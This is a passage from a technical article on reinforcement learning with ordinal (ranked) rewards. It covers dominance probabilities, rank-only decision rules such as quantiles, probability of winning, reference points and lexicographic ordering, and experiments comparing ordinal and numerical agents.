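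The *k* differences can be arranged around a circle, in order from best class to worst. The draw treats all classes alike, so the running total, which begins at the best class, is equally likely to start at any of the *k* differences. Ties have probability zero, so exactly one start keeps the total from falling below zero, the one just after the total reaches its lowest level. From any other start, the total later reaches that level and so drops below zero. The first option therefore dominates with probability 1/*k*. Similarly, only the start just after the highest level keeps the total from rising above zero, so the second option also dominates with probability 1/*k*. The probability that either option dominates the other is therefore 2/*k*.

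A and B show the rotation at work. From good to bad, B's probabilities minus A's are 0.7, −1 and 0.3.

| Order, best class first | Running totals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good, fair, bad | 0.7, −0.3, 0 | Neither dominates |
| Fair, bad, good | −1, −0.7, 0 | A dominates |
| Bad, good, fair | 0.3, 1, 0 | B dominates |

The argument also gives the chances of the cases in between. If the running total starts after its second-lowest level, the first option does worse at exactly one of the *k* − 1 pass marks. If it starts after its third-lowest level, the first option does worse at exactly two, and so on. The number of pass marks at which the first option does better is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *k* − 1. With ten classes, the first option is as likely to do better at all nine pass marks as at exactly five. *The bricklayer problem and the Strong Cycle Lemma* has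 a matching result for whole numbers in a circle that add up to 1. For each possible number of positive running totals, exactly one starting point produces it. Aurzada, Döring and Pitters (2024), in *Occupation times and areas derived from random sampling*, prove a continuous counterpart. For a broad class of random paths that start and end at zero, the share of time spent above zero is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

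The 2/*k* figure may not hold for real problems, because its derivation assumes a draw that treats all classes alike. Real options often differ in overall competence, and a robot that rarely drops things may well dominate one that often does. But once an agent has discarded the clearly bad options, those that remain are better in some respects and worse in others. Weng calls dominance "generally not very discriminating", and according to the 2012 paper, it rules out too few policies.

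How often dominance helps also depends on the option. With three classes, a formula of Fried's implies that an option with shares *b*, *f* and *g* of bad, fair and good dominates a randomly drawn opponent with probability *g*² + 2*gf* and is dominated by it with probability *b*² + 2*bf*. Action C from the earlier sampling example, with shares of 0.18, 0.30 and 0.52, dominates 58% of opponents and is dominated by 14%. The order leaves the remaining 28% open. Both probabilities are zero for an option that is certain to be fair, because almost every random opponent has some chance of good and some chance of bad. The order can't settle whether to choose the certain option over such an opponent.

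The more actions there are, the less likely it is that one dominates all the others. Averaging the same formula over random draws gives this probability, which goes beyond Fried's treatment of pairs. With three classes, it is 8/15 (about 53%) for three actions and about 28% for ten.

Some stricter orders rank fewer pairs of options. *On the restrictiveness of the hazard rate order* (Fried, 2020) studies one that requires dominance to persist when we look only at outcomes in class *j* or better, for every *j*. With five classes, it ranks a random pair with probability 1/8, compared with 2/5 for ordinary dominance. Another order requires the ratio of the two options' probabilities never to fall as the classes get better, and it ranks only 1 in 60 random pairs. An agent choosing between options before seeing any outcome doesn't need these stricter conditions, since ordinary dominance already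 guarantees the better expected value.

### Undominated options that are never best

Checking pairs of actions for dominance can also fail to rule out an action that no class values would make best. Suppose action D gives good with probability 0.3, fair with probability 0.45 and bad with probability 0.25, so its value is 0.3 + 0.45*x*. D beats A only if *x* is below about 0.55, and it beats B only if *x* is above about 0.89. No *x* satisfies both conditions, so D is never the best of the three. Yet neither A nor B dominates D, because D is more likely than A to give good and more likely than B to give at least fair.

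A coin toss between A and B dominates D. It gives a good reward with probability 0.35 and a fair or better reward with probability 0.85, compared with 0.3 and 0.75 for D. The agent can therefore discard D using only the order, provided it compares D with mixtures of actions as well as single actions.

This check does not rule out action C. If its estimated shares are exact, C is worth 0.52 + 0.30*x*. Of A, B and C, B is then best when *x* is below 0.6, C is best when *x* is between 0.6 and about 0.74, and A is best above that. The agent would need to know which range contains *x*, but not the exact value of *x*.

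### Two classes are enough when totals are equal

With only bad and good there is one pass mark, so the option with more good outcomes always dominates. This is why the choice of *r* didn't matter in Weng's result for two classes worth 0 and *r*. The 2012 paper extends that result by adding a constant to both values. When total counts are equal, any two values with good above bad lead to the same best policies, so an agent can use 0 and 1 and run ordinary Q-learning.

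Merging the three classes into two still means the designer implicitly chooses a value for fair. If fair counts as a pass, which amounts to setting *x* to 1, A always passes and B passes 70% of the time, so A wins. If only good counts as a pass, which amounts to setting *x* to 0, A never passes and B wins.

### When episodes differ in length

An *episode* is one run of a task from start to finish. Suppose an agent can choose between a short episode with one good step and a long one with a good step followed by a bad step. There are two classes and the agent knows their order, but the best choice still depends on the numbers (without discounting):

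| Values of bad and good | Short episode | Long episode | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | Short |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | Long |

Moving from the second row to the third makes a bad step better than no step at all, when before it was worse, and no change of unit can do that. Weng notes that adding a constant is no longer harmless in problems with an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves and where it takes no further action.

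One way to handle such problems is to treat stopping as a separate class worth 0 and add "stopped" steps to the short episode until it is as long as the other. The short episode then consists of good and stopped steps, and the long one of good and bad steps. The short episode dominates if stopping ranks above bad, and the long one dominates if stopping ranks below bad. The theorem applies again, but using it requires knowing where stopping ranks, which the feedback on good and bad steps doesn't include.

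Counting stopping as a class also gives the number of unknowns. There are *k* − 2 when the totals are equal, as before, and *k* − 1 when they are unequal, because stopping brings the number of classes to *k* + 1. With three reward classes and unequal totals, the second unknown is where stopping lies on the scale from bad to good.

A designer can remove the extra unknown by specifying a class that is worth exactly 0. Weng includes such a neutral class in the model, with the axiom that adding a neutral outcome to a count vector leaves it as good as before. The two-class result with values 0 and *r* also relies on knowing that one class is worth 0. It holds even when lengths differ, because multiplying all values by a positive number never changes a ranking. In the example, if a bad step is worth 0, the result is always a tie, whatever the value of a good step.

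Unequal totals can also come from unfinished learning. In the vector form of Q-learning, all counts start at zero, so a rarely tried action has a lower total than a familiar one. Until the totals converge, the comparison between actions depends on where the agent sets the zero of its reward scale. If every class has a negative value, the less familiar action looks better only because its total is lower.

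### Where the best policy changes in Weng's example

The theorem explains the reversal in Weng's two-state problem, where action *a* brings steady small rewards and action *b* brings big ones with occasional gaps. Always choosing *b* gives more big rewards (1.6 against 0), but always choosing *a* gives more rewards that are small or better (2 against 1.6). Neither policy dominates, so some numerical values that respect the order favour *a* and others favour *b*.

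Weng's two sets of numbers are examples. Dividing each set by its largest reward puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, so they can be compared.

| Big, small and no reward | *x* | Worth of *a* | Worth of *b* | Worth of *a* and *b* after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 1 and 1.6 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 0.9 | 18 | 16 | 1.8 and 1.6 |

After rescaling, *a* is worth 2*x* and *b* is worth 1.6, so the choice switches at *x* = 0.8, as found earlier. The reversal does not depend on the larger rewards in the second row, since rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 would also produce it.

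The threshold also depends on the discount rate. For a general rate γ, let *g* be the count of big rewards under *b*. The recursion from the previous section becomes

*g* = 1 + ½γ*g* + ½γ²*g*, so *g* = 1 / ((1 − γ)(1 + γ/2)).

Always choosing *a* gives a count of 1/(1 − γ) small rewards. Dividing *g* by this count gives the threshold *x* = 1/(1 + γ/2). The threshold is close to 1 for an agent that cares almost only about the next reward, 0.8 when γ is 0.5, and about 0.69 when γ is 0.9. As γ approaches 1, it falls to 2/3, the share of steps on which *b* brings a big reward in the long run. If *x* were 0.75, the agent should choose *b* at a discount rate of 0.5 but *a* at 0.9. So to choose using a fact about the class values, the agent also needs to know the counts to which it applies.

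### Which quantities the agent can determine

An agent can use class values to choose between two options, but also to judge how much it would gain, how much it would lose by making a mistake, or whether a question to a tutor is worth asking. These uses require different amounts of information about the classes' numerical values.

If each available action is certain to lead to one known class, the agent needs only the order of the classes to choose the best action. If the actions are gambles, either one must dominate the others, or the agent must know enough about the ratios between the gaps in class value to tell which side of a threshold they fall on. When neither condition holds, a rule that uses only ranks can still pick an option, but that option may not have the highest expected value.

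The order of the classes can determine which option is better without determining by how much. If B gives fair in place of bad, it beats A by 0.7(1 − *x*), which could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.7. Knowing *x* would give the gain as a share of the gap from bad to good. Comparing the gain with something outside the classes, such as a cost in money, would also require knowing how much money that gap is worth.

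Regret is a gain that the agent missed, so it has the same limits. An option that dominates all the others has no regret, whatever the class values. Otherwise, regrets under different class values can be compared only after someone chooses a common scale. In Weng's example, always choosing *a* loses 1.2 when the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and always choosing *b* loses 2 when they are 10, 9 and 0. The second loss is larger, but rescaling both sets of rewards so that the top reward is 1 changes the losses to 0.6 and 0.2, which makes the first larger. The order of the classes gives no reason to prefer either scale.

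The value of more information also depends on probabilities. Suppose *x* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. A and B are then both worth 0.7 on average. An agent that learned *x* first would choose B, worth 0.7, if *x* were 0.5, and A, worth 0.9, if *x* were 0.9, for an average of 0.8. Learning *x* is therefore worth 0.1 of the gap from bad to good, if that gap counts equally in both cases. To decide whether to ask, the agent must also express the downside of asking as a fraction of that gap. When one option dominates all the others, learning *x* can't improve the choice, so it is worth nothing.

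Trade-offs across situations add another unknown. Imagine an agent with time to improve one of two tasks. It can raise the first from bad to fair or the second from fair to good. If the class values are the same in both tasks, the first improvement is larger when *x* is above 0.5. But "good" may mean a saved life in one task and a tidy desk in the other. The agent then needs a value of *x* for each task and the size of one task's gap from bad to good relative to the other's, three numbers in all. With *m* situations of *k* classes each and equal totals within each, the number is *m*(*k* − 2) + (*m* − 1). (The same difficulty arises in training a language model on many prompts.)

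The table shows when the feedback identifies each quantity, assuming the agent knows the class counts. "Gap ratios" are the *k* − 2 numbers that place the middle classes between the worst and the best.

| Quantity | Identified by the order alone | Otherwise identified by |
|---|---|---|
| Best sure outcome | Always | Nothing more needed |
| Ranking of two gambles, equal totals | If one dominates | Gap ratios, or which side of the threshold they lie on |
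| Ranking of two gambles, unequal totals | If the order includes stopping and one dominates after padding | Gap ratios and the value of stopping |
| Size of a gain | Never, apart from its direction when one option dominates | Gap ratios, as a share of the worst-to-best gap; an outside unit for anything more |
| Regret of a choice | If the chosen option dominates all others, when it is zero | The same as for the size of a gain |
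| Worth of learning the class values | If one option dominates all others, when it is zero | Probabilities for the possible values on a common scale, and the cost of learning on that scale |
| Trade-offs across situations with separate values | If one option dominates in every situation | Gap ratios for each situation and the relative sizes of their worst-to-best gaps |

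## Choosing with rules that use only ranks

When neither option dominates the other, an agent that knows only the order of the classes can still choose by using a rule that needs no class values. Researchers have proposed several such rules. In the running example, some lead the agent to choose A, which gives fair for certain, and others lead it to choose B, which gives good with probability 0.7 and bad otherwise. None of the rules ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it, so their rankings conflict only when neither option dominates.

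### The option more likely to give the better class

Draw one outcome from each option at random. The option with the outcome in the better class wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the two options' probabilities of class *i*, numbered from worst to best, the first option wins with probability

W = Σ *p*ᵢ (*q*₁ + … + *q*ᵢ₋₁ + ½*q*ᵢ).

The agent chooses the option that wins more than half the time. B beats A with probability 0.7, so the agent picks B. It can estimate W directly from its class counts, and the designer has nothing to tune. This rule also resolves the comparison that stalled Q-learning earlier. As shares of the total, the two count vectors are (0.28, 0.425, 0.295) and (0.4, 0.15, 0.45), and the second wins narrowly, with probability 0.51.

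The size of a win does not affect the agent's choice. If *x* is 0.9, B is worth 0.2 less than A, but the agent still picks B.

With more classes, the rule can also run in a circle. Weng gives three options, each with 100 outcomes spread over five classes:

| Option | Class 1 (best) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
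| W | 49 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0 |

U beats V 51% of the time, and V beats W 51% of the time. But W beats U 74% of the time, because W wins whenever it yields class 1 (49%) and when it yields class 4 while U yields class 5 (another 25%). An agent that keeps switching to the likelier winner never settles on one option, so Weng rejects the rule.

The circle arises because each new opponent changes the class values. Comparing options by their chance of beating B amounts to giving each class a value equal to its own chance of beating B. These values are 0.15 for bad, 0.3 for fair and 0.65 for good, which puts fair at *x* = 0.3 on the usual scale. With A as the opponent, fair is at *x* = 0.5.

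Three classes are too few for a circle. A short calculation shows that if two options have shares *b* and *b*′ of bad outcomes and *g* and *g*′ of good ones, the first option's chance of winning minus its chance of losing is

(1 − *b*)(1 − *g*′) − (1 − *b*′)(1 − *g*).

The winner is therefore the option with the higher ratio (1 − *b*)/(1 − *g*), its chance of avoiding bad divided by its chance of missing good. Each option has a single ratio, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. The ratio is 2.33 for action B, 1.71 for C, 1.07 for D and 1 for A. Four classes are enough for a cycle, since W still beats U about 61% of the time after the two worst classes in Weng's table are merged.

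*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021) avoids circles by averaging each action's chance of winning over all the other available actions. This average is called the *Borda score*, after a voting method. U, V and W score 0.39, 0.50 and 0.61, so W is best. The drawback is that the ranking of two actions can depend on whether a third is available. V scores higher than U here, but without W, U would score higher than V.

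### Beating a fixed reference point

Comparing every option with the same fixed list of class counts, which Weng calls a *reference point*, also prevents circles. An option's score is the probability that an outcome drawn from it is at least as good as one drawn from the reference point.

Weng derives the rule from five axioms about preferences over class-count vectors. Four appeared earlier, namely the three conditions under which fixed class values exist and the existence of a neutral class. The fifth is that an outcome in a better class is at least as good as one in a worse class. Weng proves that preferences satisfy all five if and only if some reference point represents them, and the proof shows how to translate between the two. When the worst class is neutral, the reference point's count in each other class equals that class's value minus the value of the next class down.

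For three classes, this means that the reference's fair count is the gap from bad to fair, and its good count is the gap from fair to good. So

*x* = fair count / (fair count + good count).

Choosing a reference point is therefore the same as choosing *x*. A reference with equal numbers of fair and good outcomes sets *x* to 0.5, and the agent picks B. A reference with four fair outcomes for every good one sets *x* to 0.8, and the agent picks A. Bad outcomes in the reference have no effect, because every outcome is at least as good as a bad one. In the 2012 paper, Weng points out that equally spaced rewards correspond to a reference that yields each class equally often, so a designer who sets the values at 0, 1/2 and 1 is using that reference, perhaps without knowing it.

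The argument for the rule is that people may find it easier to choose a reference than to assign numerical rewards. For the robot on hostile ground, a designer could mark out a few acceptable paths and count how often each danger level occurs on them. For the strategy game, the reference could come from the recorded games of a good human player. The agent converts the reference's counts into class values and can then run any ordinary algorithm. But according to the 2012 paper, this replaces the problem of choosing reward values with that of choosing a reference, which may be no easier.

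The result can also depend on how ties are counted. Suppose the reference is A itself. If matching the reference counts as a success, A is best, just as when a designer merges fair with good. If only beating it counts, B is best, just as when a designer merges fair with bad. If a tie counts as half a success, *x* is 0.5 and B is best again.

Using an existing policy as the reference can favour that policy. In Weng's two-state example, making "always *a*" the reference gives small rewards the same value as big ones, and *a* comes out best. Making "always *b*" the reference gives small rewards the same value as none, and *b* comes out best. (Both results count a match as a success.)

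### Quantiles

When an option's outcomes are ordered from worst to best, its τ quantile is the class reached after a fraction τ of them, so the 0.5 quantile is the median. Formally, it is the lowest class for which the share of outcomes in that class or worse is at least τ. The rule is to choose the option with the highest τ quantile.

An agent that compares medians picks B, because B's median is good and A's is fair. An agent that compares 0.2 quantiles picks A, because that quantile is bad for B and fair for A. The choice switches at quantile level τ = 0.3, which is B's chance of a bad outcome. More generally, suppose a gamble gives good with probability *p* and bad otherwise. The agent prefers it to a sure fair outcome when *p* is above 1 − τ, so in this kind of choice, using the τ-quantile has the same effect as setting *x* to 1 − τ.

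An even chance of bad and good has no unique median. The definition above gives the *lower* median, which is bad, while the *upper* median is good. Weng lets the decision-maker choose between them, depending on whether they are optimistic or pessimistic.

Economists have studied such rules outside reinforcement learning. Manski (1988), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, compares maximizing a quantile with maximizing the probability of an outcome above a fixed critical level. Replacing the utilities with other numbers in the same order changes neither choice. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives conditions on a person's choices under which the person acts as if maximizing a quantile. Maximizing the lowest quantile means choosing the option with the best worst case, and maximizing the highest means choosing the option with the best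 best case. Rostek notes that a weighted average of the worst and best payoffs requires more than their order and ignores how likely each payoff is.

According to *Do people maximize quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022), firms already use quantiles in investment analysis and in the mining, oil and gas industries. Weng mentions value-at-risk, a standard measure of financial risk, and suggests τ = 0.05 for an agent that wants to protect itself against all but the worst 5% of outcomes. An agent using that quantile ignores how bad that 5% is. Weng counts this as robustness because extreme outcomes can't affect the choice, but it is a serious defect if the extreme outcome is a death.

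A quantile also produces many ties, because with three classes it can take only three values. An option that is good 60% of the time and bad otherwise has the same median as one that is good 90% of the time and fair otherwise, even though the second dominates the first. To break such ties, Manski adds comparisons, and Weng suggests choosing, among the options with the best quantile, the one with the most outcomes above that quantile.

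(The *mode*, the most frequent class, would be worse than useless here. Weng compares an option with shares of 0.4 bad and 0.6 fair with one that has 0.39 bad, 0.3 fair and 0.31 good. The second dominates, but its most frequent class is bad.)

In problems with many steps, Weng finds the best τ quantile by solving a series of linear programs. The first finds the policy with the smallest share of discounted outcomes in the worst class, the second finds the policy with the smallest share in the two worst classes, and so on. The search stops at the first class for which every policy has a share of at least τ in that class and those below it. That class is the best achievable τ quantile, and the policy from the previous step achieves it. Weng proves that, for a given starting state, at least one of the best policies does not randomize.

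That policy may stop being the best after the agent starts acting. In Weng's example, an agent has a 50% chance of getting to choose between two plans and a 50% chance of entering a branch that gives a bad reward 60% of the time and a fair one 40% of the time.

| Prospect | Bad | Fair | Good | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 | Good |
| Plan 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | Fair |
| Plan 1 or the other branch | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.26 | Bad |
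| Plan 2 or the other branch | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | Fair |

The agent prefers plan 2 before it knows which way things will go, but prefers plan 1 if it reaches the choice. The median violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, since mixing the same branch into both plans reverses the preference. This reversal makes ordinary Q-learning unreliable, because it finds the best action in each state separately and bases earlier decisions on that action.

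de Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2025), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, study decisions over time for someone who maximizes a quantile of a stream of future utilities. Weng instead takes the quantile over reward classes, because a quantile of total reward requires numbers that can be added.

### Best class first or worst class first

An agent can compare options the way a dictionary sorts words, by the first letter, with the second used only to break ties. Starting from the best class, it picks the option with more good outcomes and compares fair outcomes only if the options tie on good ones. Starting from the worst class, it first compares bad outcomes and prefers the option with fewer. These *lexicographic* rules need only class counts. Best-first comparison picks B, which has a 0.7 chance of a good outcome, while A has none. Worst-first comparison picks A because it has no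 chance of a bad outcome.

Weng objects that no number of outcomes in a lower class can make up for one in a higher class. The best-first rule ranks a single outcome in the best class above 100 in the second-best. It also ranks a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of good and bad otherwise above a certain fair outcome. The worst-first rule ranks a certain fair outcome above a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of bad and good otherwise. Both rules violate Weng's axiom that a repeated advantage eventually outweighs any other difference.

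With three classes and a finite list of options, best-first comparison ranks the options the same way as expected value does when *x* is close enough to 0, and worst-first comparison ranks them the same way as expected value does when *x* is close enough to 1. The last column of the following table gives, for each rule, the value of *x* that would lead to the same choices between a sure fair outcome and any gamble on good or bad.

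| Rule | A | B | Choice | Equivalent *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning | 0.3 | 0.7 | B | 0.5 |
| Median | Fair | Good | B | 0.5 |
| 0.2 quantile | Fair | Bad | A | 0.8 |
| Best class first | No chance of good | 0.7 chance of good | B | Just above 0 |
| Worst class first | No chance of bad | 0.3 chance of bad | A | Just below 1 |
| Reference with equal fair and good counts | 0.5 | 0.7 | B | 0.5 |

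(The scores in the last row are on the scale where bad is 0 and good is 1.)

Quantile and lexicographic rules replace the missing value with an attitude to risk. The other two rules replace it with a standard of comparison, which is either the other options or a chosen reference. The feedback gives no reason to prefer any of these rules over the others, so a designer needs a reason from elsewhere to pick one, just as for picking a value of *x*.

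### Healthy, unchanged and dead

Joppen and Fürnkranz use a medical example to argue against numerical rewards. A treatment can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. Assigning numbers to these outcomes implies how many recoveries make up for one death, and the researchers want to avoid setting that number.

The probability-of-winning rule doesn't avoid it. As Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge, an agent using that rule prefers a treatment to doing nothing whenever it heals more than half the patients, even if the other 49% die. They explain this by the absence of any distance between outcomes. But in a comparison with doing nothing, the rule does set a rate, which is one death for one recovery. The other rules set different ones:

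| Rule | Heals 51%, kills 49% | Heals 99.9%, kills 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning | Treat | Treat |
| Median | Treat | Treat |
| Best class first | Treat | Treat |
| 0.01 quantile | Don't treat | Treat |
| Worst class first | Don't treat | Don't treat |

Only the 0.01 quantile separates the two treatments, and it does so because someone chose 0.01 as the acceptable risk of death. It would not distinguish a treatment that kills 0.9% of patients from one that kills none, if both heal everyone else.

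Joppen and Fürnkranz's solution is a version of worst-first comparison. Their agent first compares treatments only on deaths and drops any with significantly more than the treatment with the fewest. It then applies the probability-of-winning rule to the remaining treatments, using the full scale. The significance test is necessary because estimated death rates are almost never exactly equal, so without it the agent would hardly ever reach the second comparison.

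The test used four simulated options. One treatment gave full wellbeing (a score of 1) to 80% of patients and killed the other 20%, while another gave full wellbeing to 20% and killed 80%. Doing nothing gave a score of 0.6, and a mild treatment gave 0.7. Each method was tested on 500 patients, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The table gives each method's results at the exploration setting with the fewest deaths.

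| Method | Deaths | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, a standard method that uses average scores | 42.4 | 0.739 |
| Probability of winning | 39.8 | 0.737 |
| MultiSBM, which learns from pairwise comparisons | 55.2 | 0.725 |
| Deaths first, then probability of winning | 2.4 | 0.698 |

The last method did what its designers intended, but the experiment doesn't rule out getting the same result with numerical rewards. UCB favoured the deadly treatment because its average score is 0.8 when a death scores 0. If a death scored −10, the average would be −1.2, and UCB would favour the mild treatment.

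The significance test also brings back a trade-off, and the risk of death that the agent tolerates depends on how much data it has. For example, a treatment might heal 999 patients in 1,000 and kill one. With 100 patients per treatment, the test would almost certainly not distinguish it from a treatment that kills nobody. With a million patients per treatment, the expected difference would exceed the researchers' threshold, and the agent would probably drop the treatment.

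### Experiments with ordinal rewards

*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* combines the probability-of-winning rule with Q-learning. The agent keeps a vector of class counts for each action, as in Weng's version, turns the counts into shares, and picks the action with the highest average chance of beating the others. A second version uses neural networks to predict the counts. Turning counts into shares discards the length of an episode, so the agent treats one good step the same as a hundred in a row.

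The researchers used two standard test problems. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it swings a jointed arm up to a target height. They compared the ordinal agent with two ordinary agents, one that received the original rewards and one whose rewards they had altered by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by 100.

With plain Q-learning on CartPole, the ordinal agent reached the top score of 200 sooner than the agents using the original rewards or altered rewards. On Acrobot, the agent with the original rewards was ahead after 400 episodes, but after 10,000 it and the ordinal agent both succeeded about 30% of the time. With neural networks and 1,000 episodes, all three agents did about equally well on CartPole. On Acrobot, the ordinal agent and the agent with the original rewards succeeded nearly every time, while the agent with altered rewards succeeded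 about 60% of the time. The ordinal agent needed about twice as much computing time on Acrobot.

These results show that an agent can learn well from ranks on these two problems. They provide little evidence about unknown gaps between classes, because the alteration changed the unit and the zero point but not the relative sizes of the gaps. Changing the zero point can matter when episodes differ in length.

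Joppen and Fürnkranz applied the same rule to *Monte Carlo tree search*, a planning method that simulates many possible continuations and averages the results for each action. In platform games, this method is known for avoiding worthwhile risks. Jumping over a gap usually leads to progress but sometimes to death, and the few deaths pull its average below the average for standing still. The ordinal version replaces the average with the Borda score, so it favours jumping if jumping more often gives the better result.

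A rule that uses only ranks doesn't always favour riskier actions than averaging does. The 2019 version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* gives an example in which one action scores 0.1, 1 and 0.1 in three simulations, and another scores 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first action has the higher average, 0.4 to 0.3, but the ordinal rule favours the second because it wins two-thirds of the pairwise comparisons between their scores.

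The researchers tested the method on seven video games, each with four limits on the number of simulated moves, for 28 settings in total. In each setting, every search method used the best of 36 parameter combinations, and they ranked the methods by win rate and score.

| Method | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Ordinal tree search | 1.6 |
| Standard tree search | 2.5 |
| YOLOBOT, a competition-winning agent | 2.6 |
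| Tree search from pairwise preferences | 3.5 |
| MIXMAX, which adds weight to the highest result seen | 4.7 |

The advantage varied by game. With 10,000 simulated moves in *Whackamole*, the ordinal and standard methods both won every game, but the ordinal method averaged a score of 72.5, compared with 44.4 for the standard method. With 500 simulated moves in *Zelda*, the standard method won 75% of games and the ordinal method won 62.5%. The standard method's results also depend on the values assigned to outcomes, and the experiment tested only one choice. The researchers gave defeats the bottom third of the scale, unfinished games the middle third and victories the top third, and they note that other values could probably improve the standard method's results.

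*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2019) uses a reference point that moves as the agent learns. The paper modifies AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero's reward normally depends only on whether it wins, loses or draws, so a fast win gets the same reward as a slow one. Rewarding speed would mean deciding how much a faster win is worth. The paper instead ranks all possible results, with faster wins above slower ones, and sets the reward for a game to the fraction of recent games with a worse result, so a result better than 80% of them gets a reward of 0.8.

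The reward for a given result changes during training, so the program predicts the result of the game and the number of moves remaining instead of predicting the reward directly. It then converts these predictions into a reward using the latest 125 games.

The test was a small game with two chess kings on a three-by-nine board, where each player tries to capture the other's king or reach the opposite end. The researchers measured how far each program fell short of a perfect player, with points for speed. Programs with the usual win-or-lose reward never reached perfect play by this measure. Programs with a hand-tuned reward for speed reached it quickly, but their reward was the same formula the researchers used to score them. The ranking-based program played randomly at first because it had no past games to compare with, then caught up quickly.

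The kings' game involves no chance, and Schmidt and colleagues note that in theory any reward that increases with the ranking would lead to optimal play. So the experiment tests how fast the program learns, not whether it makes the right trade-offs when the values matter. For games where the ranking leaves out something important, they propose a bonus for winning outright, but someone has to choose its numerical value.

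*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trains agents on multi-step tasks using only comparisons. On average, its updates work like those of a standard method that uses a run's win rate against other runs in place of its future reward. If 25% of the comparisons are wrong, the method still works when the errors are concentrated among near-ties, but it collapses when they occur at random. The method ranks actions by their true values when the environment involves no chance. Otherwise, it can prefer an action with a lower average reward, as the probability-of-winning rule does when it picks B and *x* is 0.9.

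## Choosing when many reward values remain possible

An agent that doesn't use a rank-only rule can keep every assignment of class values that fits the feedback and compare the options under each one. For A (fair for certain) and B (good with probability 0.7, otherwise bad), this means considering every *x* between 0 and 1. The agent then needs a way to choose one option given that range.

### The value set and its corners

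If the worst of four classes has value 0 and the best has value 1, the two middle values must satisfy 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *y* ≤ 1. These inequalities define a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With *k* classes, they define a *polytope*, the counterpart of a polygon in *k* − 2 dimensions, with *k* − 1 corners. *Maximum Entropy Utility* (Abbas, 2006) gives its volume as 1/(*k* − 2)!. With ten classes, the volume is 1/40,320, which is the probability that eight values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 put the middle classes in the right order.

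Each corner corresponds to a pass mark, with every class below the mark worth 0 and every other class worth 1. The difference in worth between two options changes linearly with the class values, so its smallest and largest values lie at corners. Comparing running totals to test for dominance is therefore the same as checking the corners. (Neighbouring classes never quite tie, so the true values can approach a corner but not reach it.)

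Further feedback, such as a tutor's answers, adds constraints and shrinks the polytope.

### Ranking options only when all values agree

The most cautious response is to prefer one option to another only if it is better under every assignment in the value set. Before any further feedback, this rule is the same as dominance, which leaves A and B unranked. If the agent learns that *x* is below 0.6, B is better under every remaining value.

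Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, work out which preferences have this form. They drop von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition, so a person may have no preference between two gambles. They keep transitivity and independence, and they weaken continuity. They prove that preferences meeting these conditions correspond to a set of utility functions, and that the person prefers one gamble to another when every function in the set gives it the higher expected utility. Conversely, any set of bounded utility functions produces preferences that meet the conditions. (The match can be looser for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, which don't arise here.)

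One of their examples shows why they had to weaken continuity. It has three rewards, bad, fair and good, worth 0, *x* and 1, where *x* can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Fair ranks between bad and good, so the usual condition requires some gamble on good and bad that is worse than fair and another that is better. Neither exists, because the comparison would have to hold for every allowed *x*. Even a 99% chance of good is worse than fair if *x* is 0.995, and even a 1% chance is better than fair if *x* is 0.005. Their weaker condition applies to two convergent sequences of gambles. If each gamble in the first sequence is worse than its counterpart in the second, and the second sequence's limit is worse than some other gamble, then the first sequence's limit is also worse than that gamble.

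Different sets of utility functions can lead to the same preferences. If *x* is either 0.2 or 0.8, the agent prefers the same gambles as it would if *x* could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, because a gamble that is better at both ends is also better in between. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use the largest set that fits the preferences.

A small improvement to one option can show whether an agent is indifferent or has no preference. Suppose B⁺ gives good with probability 0.71 and bad otherwise. It dominates B, but the order of the classes doesn't rank either against A. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, the extra percentage point would make it prefer B⁺ to A. In *Ensemble prospectism*, Kaivanto (2017) calls such preferences "mildly sweetened" and proposes a way to choose using all the complete rankings consistent with them.

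An agent with no preference between two options must still act. It can hand the choice to a person. If it instead treats any unranked swap as acceptable, it may trade B⁺ for A and then A for B, ending up with an option that B⁺ dominates without making a swap it considered bad. To avoid this, it has to remember which options it has already given up.

### Maximising the worst case

The agent could instead judge each option by its lowest possible worth, a rule known as *maximin*. A is worth *x*, which could be close to 0, while B is worth 0.7 whatever *x* is. The agent therefore picks B. Randomising doesn't help, since any chance of picking A reduces the lowest possible expected worth.

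This rule uses only one end of the range, so it leaves out the 0.25 that B loses compared with A if the true *x* is 0.95. It also penalises an option for a low worth even where every other option would do as badly or worse.

### Minimising the largest regret

Regret compares an option only with what the agent could have achieved under the same class values. If *x* is below 0.7, choosing A loses 0.7 − *x*, at most 0.7. If *x* is above 0.7, choosing B loses *x* − 0.7, at most 0.3. An agent that must pick one action and wants to minimize its largest possible regret picks B.

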